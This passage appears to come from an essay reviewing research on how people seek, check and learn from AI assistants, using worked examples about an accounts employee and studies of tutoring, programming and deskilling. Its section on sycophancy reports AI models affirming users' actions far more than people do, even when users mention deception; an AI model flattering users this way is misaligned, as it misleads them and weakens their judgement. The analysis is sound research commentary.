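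None of these studies shows that removing judgement raises the executive share, separately from the effect of making help faster or more capable. People also ask human helpers for answers. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier research in which students wanted solutions from teaching assistants and often got them. When Tompkins and colleagues asked students to compare the AI tutor with human assistants, 25 mentioned its availability as an advantage, while only 8 mentioned lower social barriers. The earlier prediction that people will ask a chatbot for whole answers because nobody is judging them is plausible but unproven. In an experiment described later, 61% of people used AI mainly for direct answers, but that figure alone can't show why they did.

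### When follow-up questions are free

The earlier prediction also depended on the accounts employee having to choose between a hint and an answer. With a chatbot, she can get the finished formula and then ask why it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation is worth 3 points to her, the time it takes subtracts 1, and the embarrassment of asking her colleague subtracts another 4. Asking him to explain would leave her 2 points worse off, so she would take his formula and leave. Asking the chatbot would leave her 2 points better off. Removing the social cost would therefore lead her to make an extra instrumental request, even though her first request was executive.

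Some students seem to value being able to ask again. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* found that students' main reasons for using AI included support for repeated attempts, convenience and less social pressure. In *Prompting for Scaffolding*, Sørhaug found that follow-up requests for clarification recurred in 895 prompts from 108 pupils in Norwegian schools. In the programming course that Rinja and colleagues studied, stronger students more often received an explanation and an example and then asked another question.

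But Cheng and colleagues' students had longer conversations with the human tutor than with the AI, although follow-up questions to the AI would not have bothered anyone. A tutor may keep the conversation going by asking what the student is trying to say, while a chatbot's first reply may seem complete enough to end it. More than half of the conversations in Tompkins and colleagues' study also ended after three student messages or fewer. Many of those students probably had what they needed, since short conversations had the highest rate of completed challenges. Likewise, once the accounts employee has a formula that seems to work, she has little reason to write again unless she wants to understand it.

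## Do people check less when asking is easy?

People often accept AI answers with little checking, but there is no direct evidence that they check less because asking no longer embarrasses them. Embarrassment affects whether someone asks, while checking the answer is a separate, later decision. Easier asking could still affect checking indirectly, and in one way it should lead people to check more.

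### When a check is worth the trouble

A simple rule is to check an answer when the chance of error multiplied by the loss from an error exceeds the value of the time checking takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the chatbot's formulas are wrong, that a wrong one would lose the accounts employee 100 points, and that the time she needs to run a formula on last month's lists is worth 3 points. An unchecked formula then loses her 5 points on average, so checking is worthwhile. If she believes that only 2% are wrong, she expects to lose only 2 points and skips a check that was worth making.

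This rule doesn't include the social cost of her original question, because she has already asked by the time she has a formula to check, and checking it won't undo any embarrassment. Removing that cost can therefore change her checking only indirectly, by changing what she believes about the error rate, how much of the loss falls on her, or how hard the check is.

The rule also assumes that a check finds every error and that she bears the whole loss. If last month's lists would reveal only six in ten errors, the check prevents 3 points of loss on average but also takes 3 points to do, so she does equally well by skipping it. And if her employer bears most of the loss, she may skip a check that the office would want done, just as she might hide her formulas from a colleague who could catch the errors in them.

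People seem to behave roughly as the rule predicts. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when checking it took less effort than solving the problem themselves. Explanations of the AI's reasoning kept people from accepting wrong recommendations only if the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile.

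*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers similar evidence. In one of its online experiments, a chatbot's claims about data included deliberate errors. People appeared to rate the false claims as less accurate when they came with citations than with computer code or no explanation. In the other experiment, all the claims were correct, and people tended to rate those with citations as more accurate than those with no explanation. So citations may help people tell true claims from false ones, rather than just making them more suspicious or more trusting.

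### How easy asking could reduce checking

No experiment seems to vary only whether other people can judge the asker and then measure checking. Almog came closest, but he varied who could see workers relying on AI, not who could see them asking. The observed workers got no better at spotting bad recommendations. The evidence for each way that easy asking might reduce checking is therefore indirect.

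A person who can ask without embarrassment may do less work before asking. The accounts employee used to struggle for twenty minutes first, and in that time she may have learned what the lists contained and roughly what total to expect, which would help her notice a wrong answer. If she asks after two minutes, she knows less about the problem, so checking the answer may take longer and catch fewer errors.

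Students who plan their use of AI say they check more, though the link is modest. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, surveyed 382 American undergraduates. Planning, such as setting clear objectives before a session, had a correlation of 0.30 with checking, such as comparing facts with authoritative sources, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in reported checking. Setting objectives is also different from trying the problem first, so the survey only weakly supports the idea that asking early makes people worse at checking.

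People also have more answers to check when asking is easy. In the earlier example, the employee asked four questions a week when asking had a social cost and nine when it took only her time. Suppose a wrong answer loses her ten times what the question was worth to her, 5% of answers are wrong, and each check takes time worth 3 points. Checking is then worthwhile only for questions worth more than 6 points, which are the four she used to ask her colleague. She goes from checking every answer to checking four in nine, but she still checks the same four. Skipping the other five makes sense because checking them would take time worth 15 points and prevent only 10 points of loss on average.

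A fall in the share of answers that people check therefore doesn't show that they have become careless. It would be more worrying if the extra answers left the accounts employee too tired or distracted to check the important four properly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of proposed plans, and that paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for this kind of review. Its assistant also generated the prompts, whereas the accounts employee decides how many questions she asks. Still, this is some evidence that people review each item less carefully when there are many.

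### Losing a colleague's hesitation

A colleague warns the asker when he pauses, refuses to guess or admits that he doesn't know. Suppose he is wrong 5% of the time overall but hesitates over one question in five. He is wrong about 17% of those questions and 2% of the rest. An employee who asks him can choose to check only the hesitant answers. If she asks a chatbot that is also wrong 5% of the time but sounds equally sure of every answer, its tone doesn't help her decide which answers to check. The table applies these invented numbers to 100 questions, with the same costs as in the first example.

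| Helper and what she checks | Cost of checking | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, hesitant answers only | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Chatbot, every answer | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Chatbot, no answers | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The chatbot is as accurate as her colleague, but she is worse off using it, even if she responds sensibly. She does worst if she takes its steady tone to mean what it would mean from her colleague and assumes that only 2% of its answers are wrong.

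A chatbot can also express doubt, which may help. Welzel and Vincent cite research by Kim and colleagues, which found that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers containing wording such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Any harm from missing signs of doubt has little to do with embarrassment. It comes from changing the helper rather than from making the question private, because an anonymous colleague answering through a computer could still hesitate.

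### Having nobody to answer to

The colleague might also think less of her for asking a careless question or for using his formula without looking at it. She doesn't have that reason to be careful with a chatbot. How much this matters depends on how many other people would notice an error.

Fear of consequences makes people careful. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 workers who used generative AI at least once a week, and 116 said they thought critically about its output to avoid bad outcomes, such as faulty code or conflict with other people. One used ChatGPT to help write professional development documents for pharmacists and double-checked the result because a bad entry could lead to suspension. But these consequences come from the people who receive the work, so they remain whether the help came from a colleague or a chatbot.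 The accounts employee's manager will see a wrong total in either case.

Having other people involved can also reduce checking. Eleven workers in the survey said thinking critically about the output was not part of their job. One used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left the checking to colleagues in another part of the team. That is reasonable if those colleagues do check, but risky if they assume the writer already has.

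### Assistants that agree too readily

A human helper may also object to the question, for instance by pointing out that the employee is trying to match the wrong lists. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to tell people what they want to hear, is less likely to object. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception.

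The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

People who trust an AI more might underestimate its chance of error and so check less. But these experiments measured opinions and intentions rather than whether people checked anything. Advice about a quarrel with a friend is also hard to check, since there may be no agreed right answer. The results are better evidence that agreeable answers bring people back than that they make people less careful.

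Sycophancy could do more harm when someone is trying to check. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses mathematically how a rational person would respond if an AI chose examples to fit the person's theory instead of drawing them from the world as it is. Suppose the accounts employee believes her formula works for every supplier and asks the chatbot for some test cases. If it offers ten suppliers whose lists never change format, the formula passes all ten tests, but she learns nothing about whether it works for the supplier whose list does change.

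She has reasoned correctly from a misleading sample, so checking the ten results more carefully wouldn't help. In the paper's comparison, people who saw a random sequence of examples had to deal with numbers that fitted the true rule but violated their expectations, while people who saw only examples chosen to fit their theory did not.

### Asking a second question as a check

A follow-up question can be an easy way to check an answer. The employee can ask the chatbot what would make the formula fail, or ask it to explain each part. Asking a colleague the same thing could be awkward, because she might seem to doubt him after he had done her a favour. The social cost of asking therefore enters the checking rule when checking means asking another person.

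Suppose asking a second question catches half of the errors and takes time worth half a point. If 5% of answers are wrong and each error loses her 100 points, the second question saves her 2.5 points on average. She won't question her colleague if doing so also causes her 4 points of embarrassment. Questioning the chatbot is worthwhile even if she believes that only 2% of its answers are wrong, because she would still expect to save 1 point for half a point of time.

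Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of this kind of questioning in 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January. In 86% of them, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving to a new task. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users in the others, and 4 times as likely to point out missing context.

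The link between building on earlier replies and questioning answers is what one would expect if easy follow-up questions encouraged checking, but it is weak evidence that they do. A user who questions an answer has already built on an earlier reply, so the two measures partly overlap by definition. Careful people may also do both more often.

When Claude produced something such as a document or a piece of code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that finished-looking work may seem not to need questioning, but also that people may test it outside the chat. For example, if the accounts employee checked the formula by running it in her spreadsheet, the chat would not show it.

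A second question also has a weakness as a check, because the same assistant answers it. One worker in the survey by Lee and colleagues asked an AI to fix an error in his code, and it kept recommending the same wrong solution even after he asked for a different one. Running the formula on last month's lists would be a more independent test.

### What people say they do and what logs record

Workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues described 936 tasks in which they had used AI, and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. The researchers counted refining a prompt as critical thinking, so the share of tasks in which workers checked the answer may be lower. Among the workers, 125 described judging output by clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge. Only 23 described checking the sources the AI cited.

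For each extra point of confidence that AI could do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that workers reported thinking critically fell by half, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. The odds rose by about 30% for each point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, and by about 36% for each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

These results fit the checking rule. A worker who is confident in the AI thinks an error is unlikely, and one who knows the subject finds checking easier. But the survey can't show that the confidence was misplaced. One worker who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional saw no need for critical thinking because they knew it could do this simple job, and the worker may well have been right.

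The workers' reasons for not thinking critically included trust in the AI (83 workers), trivial tasks (55) and lack of time (44). Also, 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, sometimes because they didn't know the subject. None of the researchers' categories concerned embarrassment, but the survey did not ask about it, and people might not connect it with checking even if asked.

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* tracked participants' behaviour instead of relying on their memory. Besides the ChatGPT and human-expert groups described earlier, one group revised its essays on the future of education with a checklist tool that gave writing feedback, and another had no extra help. Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about 2 points more than those in each other group. But the groups did not differ in how much they learned about the topic or in how well they applied their knowledge in a test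 about AI in healthcare.

The researchers used clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes to infer when students were planning, reading or evaluating their work. They concluded that students in the ChatGPT group evaluated their own work less than those in the groups with the expert or the checklist, and warned of "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students might leave planning and judging their essays to the AI.

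The evidence for this is weaker than the name suggests. The checklist, which guided students to judge their work against the marking criteria, increased self-evaluation compared with having no help. The human expert did not increase it, and ChatGPT neither increased nor reduced it. Students with ChatGPT differed from those with the expert mainly in the order of their activities. Those with the expert moved more often between the task instructions and evaluating their essays, while those with ChatGPT kept returning to the chat.

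The logs recorded conversations with ChatGPT in a separate category, so a student who asked it to criticise a paragraph would probably not have counted as evaluating the essay. The evaluation category also did not measure whether students checked ChatGPT's advice. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites the experiment as a sign that frequent use of AI can foster metacognitive laziness, but the students used ChatGPT for only an hour in a single session.

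Students may check AI answers less than they say they do. Hossain and Nawmi's students rated themselves an average of 5.1 out of 7 for critically evaluating AI output. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine AI systems questions and judged the accuracy of the answers. They seldom used the references. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Average satisfaction was nonetheless above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

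Twelve students are too few to establish how often people check references. They also had little to lose from a wrong answer about why leaves change colour, and may have known enough to judge it without clicking on the references. Under the checking rule, even careful people would click on few references in that situation.

Programmers working on their own projects have more at stake. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used AI programming assistants. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the assistant or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure, so they were hardly accepting its work blindly.

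But some problems are easier to notice than others. In sessions where the assistant had written more than 99% of the code, an automatic scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Yet users objected about as often in both kinds of session. Users complain when a program crashes, but they may not notice a security weakness in one that works. The accounts employee would likewise notice an error message sooner than a slightly wrong total.

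The comparison can't show that lack of checking caused the extra weaknesses, because developers chose which tasks to hand over to the AI. They had also agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical users.

### Why acceptance is hard to count in generated text

Researchers can measure reliance fairly easily when an AI recommends one answer out of several. In Almog's image-sorting task, for instance, they can count how often workers switched to a wrong recommendation.

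People rarely face such a clear choice with generated text. Suppose a chatbot drafts a one-page report for the accounts employee. She corrects a date, rewrites the opening and keeps its incorrect explanation for a late payment. Classifying the report as either accepted or rejected would miss her corrections or the error she kept. She could also change every sentence and still keep the chatbot's mistaken argument. Hossain and Nawmi point out that people develop a text with AI over many steps, and that there may be no single correct version to compare it with.

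The Generative AI Reliance Types Scale is a questionnaire that measures how students use AI rather than how often they accept its output. Its 20 statements cover planned use, critical evaluation of the output, handing over small jobs such as rephrasing, discussing ideas with the AI, and dependence. A typical dependence statement describes accepting AI output by default even when the student could have written the section.

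How much students reported critically evaluating AI output was almost unrelated to their dependence scores, with a correlation of only −0.09. A student might verify every date in an essay but accept the argument without question. Another might ignore AI suggestions altogether and have little to check.

Students who used AI to discuss ideas reported more critical evaluation (correlation 0.37) but also more dependence (0.55). This is another reason not to treat a long conversation with a chatbot as proof of independent thinking. The questionnaire is limited because students may not notice what they accept by default or may not want to admit it.

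Welzel and Vincent had 47 people write two responses to a short story, with an AI suggestion available for at least one of the responses. They measured how closely each response resembled the AI's suggestion. They included responses by people who hadn't seen the suggestion, because two people writing about the same story will produce some similar sentences anyway. People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote responses that were more like it.

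This measure can detect influence even when nobody copies a whole sentence, but it can't detect overreliance by itself. Welzel and Vincent made sure that the suggestions were accurate, so a participant who followed one closely was not accepting an error. To measure overreliance, a researcher would also need to know which parts of a suggestion were wrong and whether they appeared in the final text.

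### When fewer checks make sense

Checking less can be the right response to a better assistant. If the chatbot's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, checking 100 formulas still takes 300 points from the employee but prevents, on average, only one 100-point error. She should stop making routine checks, although she will then accept about one wrong formula in every hundred.

Accepting that formula is still overreliance, because the output is wrong. But it doesn't show that her decision to stop checking was a mistake. Judging that requires comparing the errors she lets through with the effort it would have taken to find them. A researcher who counts only how often people check can't tell whether they have become complacent or have correctly noticed that the assistant has improved, because checking would fall equally in both cases.

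*SWE-Together* (2026), a test of programming assistants based on real sessions, gives some support to the more favourable explanation. Simulated users corrected the more capable assistants far less often, so better assistants can need less correction. But a test with simulated users can't show whether real people adjust their checking by the right amount.

Experienced users also supervise less closely in some respects. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of the company's programming assistant. New users automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. They may have learned when it was reliable or grown tired of approving each step. The assistant was also improving during this period, and users were giving it more ambitious tasks.

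Bigger tasks can make checking worthwhile again even as errors become rarer. If the accounts employee used to ask for one formula and now asks for the whole payment run, an error might lose 1,000 points instead of 100. A 1% chance of error then means an expected loss of 10 points, twice the original formula's. Checking will probably take more effort too, since there is more to look through.

She also needs to check some answers to find out how often the chatbot is wrong, but she would learn little from testing ten formulas and finding that they all work. That will happen about 60% of the time if the error rate is 5%, and about 82% of the time if it is 2%. In the first example, the decision to check depended on which of those two rates applied, so ten good results would give her little basis for deciding that it is safe to stop.

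## What can people do afterwards without the assistant?

When researchers take away an AI assistant and then test people, those who had used it to get answers usually do worse than people who never had it, while those who had used it for hints or explanations usually do about as well. Some people do better after working with AI, including students in one trial who took a second test a week later. But most of these tests come within an hour or so of using the assistant, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a year of daily use.

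Poor unassisted performance can have several causes. Suppose the chatbot goes down for a day and the accounts employee writes only five of the ten formulas she needs. If she could write only five before she started using it, she has failed to learn. If she could write eight, she may have lost some of her skill, or she may still know how to write all eight but give up on three because the work now feels slow. To tell which, her manager would need to know what she could do before and how hard she tried that day. She needs teaching if she never learned, but may only need a deadline if she is giving up early.

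### High practice scores and low exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on problems, then took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had an open chatbot running GPT-4, which would give answers. Others had a guided tutor running the same model, with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

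| | Books and notes | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score out of 100 | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam score out of 100 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, with a margin of error from about 1 point to about 10. The guided group showed no such loss, but it showed no gain either, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly misjudged both tools.

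The two tools differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the solution they gave away. Pupils most often asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues sent it that message repeatedly, it was right only 51% of the time. The guided tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to every problem. Pupils with the open chatbot might therefore have done badly because it taught them wrong methods.

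The researchers could partly test whether wrong methods were to blame, because each exam problem resembled a practice problem. If they were, pupils should have lost most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but there was no clear sign of this. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the loss would have remained even on problems the chatbot always got right, though they are imprecise enough to be consistent with no loss on those problems. Today's chatbots would seldom get such problems wrong, so pupils copying answers instead of practising is the more relevant worry now.

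There are good signs that the pupils copied the chatbot's answers. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although the pupils knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the arithmetic errors. This also suggests that they weren't checking the answers. Pupils with the guided tutor sent more messages and increasingly offered their own attempts.

The pupils with the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. The comparison group had no laptops, so the laptops themselves could explain some of the difference. But the guided group also had laptops and did not fall behind.

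Pupils took the exam at the end of the same session, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasted. Few of them had mastered the material they were practising, so the gap shows a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill.

### Giving up sooner

Adults can also do worse at something they learned years ago when they lose access to an assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a chatbot that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20%, compared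 with 11%.

That gap is probably too large because the researchers excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check that a few people failed, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it.

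By a rough calculation, this could account for the whole gap. If the same proportion of each group struggled with fractions, the AI group still contained about 44 people who would have failed the rule without help. If none of them solved any test problems, the rest of the AI group would have solved about 75%, and the gap would disappear. They probably solved some, so this is the extreme case, but we can't tell from the first experiment how large the effect is.

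Liu and colleagues fixed this in their second experiment. They gave 667 people three easy problems before anyone had AI and excluded people based on those scores, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar showing solutions those people had already seen, so that both groups lost something from the screen before the test. People who had used AI solved 71% of the test problems, and the others solved 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

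The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available | | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so this table doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. Those who ignored the chatbot worked through the problems alone, just like the group without one, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the test. The chatbot can hardly have caused that difference, so they were probably keener or better at fractions. People who took answers scored 12 points below the group without a chatbot, and some of that gap could also come from differences between the people themselves. The groups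 had scored about the same on the early problems, but three easy problems are a poor test of who will persist with hard ones.

In the third experiment, people answered five reading comprehension questions with or without a chatbot, then three more without one. Those who had used AI got 76% of the last three right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time. So the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, and it appears after less than 15 minutes.

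People are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Those without AI had just warmed up on a dozen similar problems, which may explain part of the gap. The rest may come from reduced persistence. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant help changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so doing it alone feels harder than before.

The low stakes make the result harder to apply elsewhere. People received the same pay however many problems they solved, and the researchers told them there was no penalty for wrong answers. Someone who has just seen the assistant solve fraction problems in seconds might reasonably see no point in solving three more by hand for no extra pay. The accounts employee can't skip the payment report, so she might take longer over it instead.

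In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid people for correct answers and found that some who had had access to AI later worked more slowly without it. In their experiment, 124 adults used clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some could pay an AI to reveal the position of one object, for either 0.1 or 0.18 points depending on their group. A solved puzzle earned 1 point. In the final round, without AI, the groups placed objects equally accurately, but those who had been offered the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those offered the higher price and 92 for those who had never had AI. The puzzles differed from Liu's fractions in more than pay, so the pay may not be why people kept trying.

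### Learning new code at work

Inexperienced workers often have to learn a tool while using it to finish a job. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) recreated this situation with 52 mostly junior software developers. They had to write two small features using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. About half had an AI assistant that could produce correct code on request. Afterwards, all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI.

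According to a summary by Anthropic, developers in the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. Anthropic describes this as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the other group's score, so it isn't comparable to the 17% in the Turkish trial. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. Repeated failure also went with better learning in the geometry tutor. A developer who hasn't learned to find faults will take longer to check the next piece of AI-written code, and so will be more tempted to skip the check.

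Anthropic also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Pattern of use | Developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked AI to write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had AI fix or verify code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
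| Got code first, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |

The developers chose these patterns themselves, so, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the experiment shows the average effect of AI but not whether the patterns caused the differences between them. The 86% average comes from only two people, which makes it very weak evidence. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as developers who had no AI, so asking for explanations seems to have avoided a loss without producing a gain.

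The two people who scored 86% worked at first almost exactly like those who handed everything over, but then asked follow-up questions about the code they had received. The accounts employee could ask the same kind of questions about a finished formula.

Developers who repeatedly had AI debug for them got the lowest scores and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. They asked many questions, but they mainly wanted the problem fixed, so a count of their messages would have made them look more engaged than they were.

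Someone can also have a skill without understanding a particular piece of work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a small browser game. Some used an agent, an AI that edited their files directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, which they had to adapt. The students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked.

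Everyone then had to add features to the game with only the limited chatbot. The agent's users did only slightly better than the others, although they had started with more complete programs. When the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent's users did worse. The accounts employee could likewise be good at formulas in general and still struggle to change one she had never read.

Unlike the Turkish pupils, the students in Balepur and colleagues' study reported that they understood less with the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. Telling people that they are learning less may therefore do little to change how they work.

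### Gains that lasted

Ordinary chatbots can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn and write an essay about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Half of the computer labs allowed AI, with an ordinary ChatGPT account open on each computer, and half forbade it. Students then took a test without AI or other resources. Those from the labs that allowed AI scored 6.3 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 56.3%. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but useful.

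About a week later everyone took a longer test, again without AI, and the advantage was 0.27 standard deviations, so the students had not just remembered the answers for a few minutes. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI showed lasting declines in performance.

Contractor and Reyes's students mostly used AI in ways that left them work to do themselves. Of those allowed to use it, 44% had it explain difficult concepts, 23% had it summarise readings and only 16% had it draft text. About 31% did not use it at all. Students allowed to use AI spent less time drafting than the others and more time reading and looking things up, which probably helped on a test of facts and concepts. The students also knew that tests were coming, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery.

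Students who had been allowed to use AI while learning broke the rules against outside help more often during the test, which could have raised their scores. The trial also covered just three unfamiliar topics at one selective college, and the students might use AI quite differently for an assignment with a close deadline.

The best evidence of lasting gains at work comes from an unplanned event during a study of customer-support agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and the AI did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

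Those figures probably reflect some learning, not just newcomers copying good suggestions. When the software failed and agents had to answer customers alone, they still handled chats faster than they had before they ever used AI. The improvement was slight for agents who lost the suggestions after one month, but clear for those who lost them after three.

The outages were a rough test. The researchers did not know whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so they mainly measured how long it lasted, and a short chat isn't always a good one. The estimated improvement was larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the AI was working (10% to 15%). Agents are unlikely to work faster without help than with it, so the outage chats may have been easier. The results suggest that agents kept some of what they had learned, but don't show how much.

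Agents who had closely followed the AI's suggestions improved quickly and kept the improvement during outages. Those who had often ignored the suggestions showed no improvement during outages. The researchers did not divide the outage results by experience, so it is unclear whether newcomers, who had gained the most, also kept the most.

### Losing a skill one already had

The customer-support agents were mostly gaining a skill, so researchers need to start with experts to test whether AI erodes an existing one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

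The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so other changes that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from others in ways that age and sex don't capture.

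The doctors' results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In 20 earlier trials that the researchers cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had become worse even with its help, but a change in patients or workload would also explain why the later detection rates were low both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

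Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest. An unusually high rate over a few months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so some decline at those clinics was likely with or without AI. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and had used the AI for about three months, so if it did cause some of the fall, they probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI support might make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it. Lapses of attention might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as serious for the patient.

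The doctors in this study never had to ask for help, because the AI marked the screen on its own. We can therefore learn something about reliance from the result, but almost nothing about the social cost of asking.

### Why some people gain and others lose

An assistant seems most likely to do harm when it replaces practice that would have taught the person something. The Turkish pupils gave up working through problems similar to those on their exam. Contractor and Reyes's students gave up some drafting, but their tests measured knowledge of the topic. The same amount of AI use can therefore help with one skill and harm another. The essay experiment described earlier is consistent with this, since students produced better essays with ChatGPT without learning more about the topic.

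Wu and colleagues tried to separate how often people asked for help from how much work they did themselves. They measured the share of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. People who spent a larger share working alone improved more. After the researchers adjusted for that share and for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict improvement. The accounts employee might learn more from trying a formula for five minutes and then asking three questions than from asking one question immediately. But people chose how long to try first, so those who were learning quickly may have had less need to ask.

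Most of the evidence favours asking for hints and explanations over asking for answers. People who copied answers to fraction problems, for example, did the worst on the test. The customer-support agents are an exception, since those who copied the AI's suggestions most closely seemed to learn the most.

A person who types "answer?" can copy the number without reading the problem, whereas a support agent has to read the suggested reply, decide whether it fits and deal with whatever the customer writes next. This makes the reply more like a worked example, and the customer's response shows the agent whether it was any good. The agents also got regular practice without help, since the AI offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats even when it was working. Another possible explanation is that agents who learned quickly may also have been quick to see that the suggestions were worth following.

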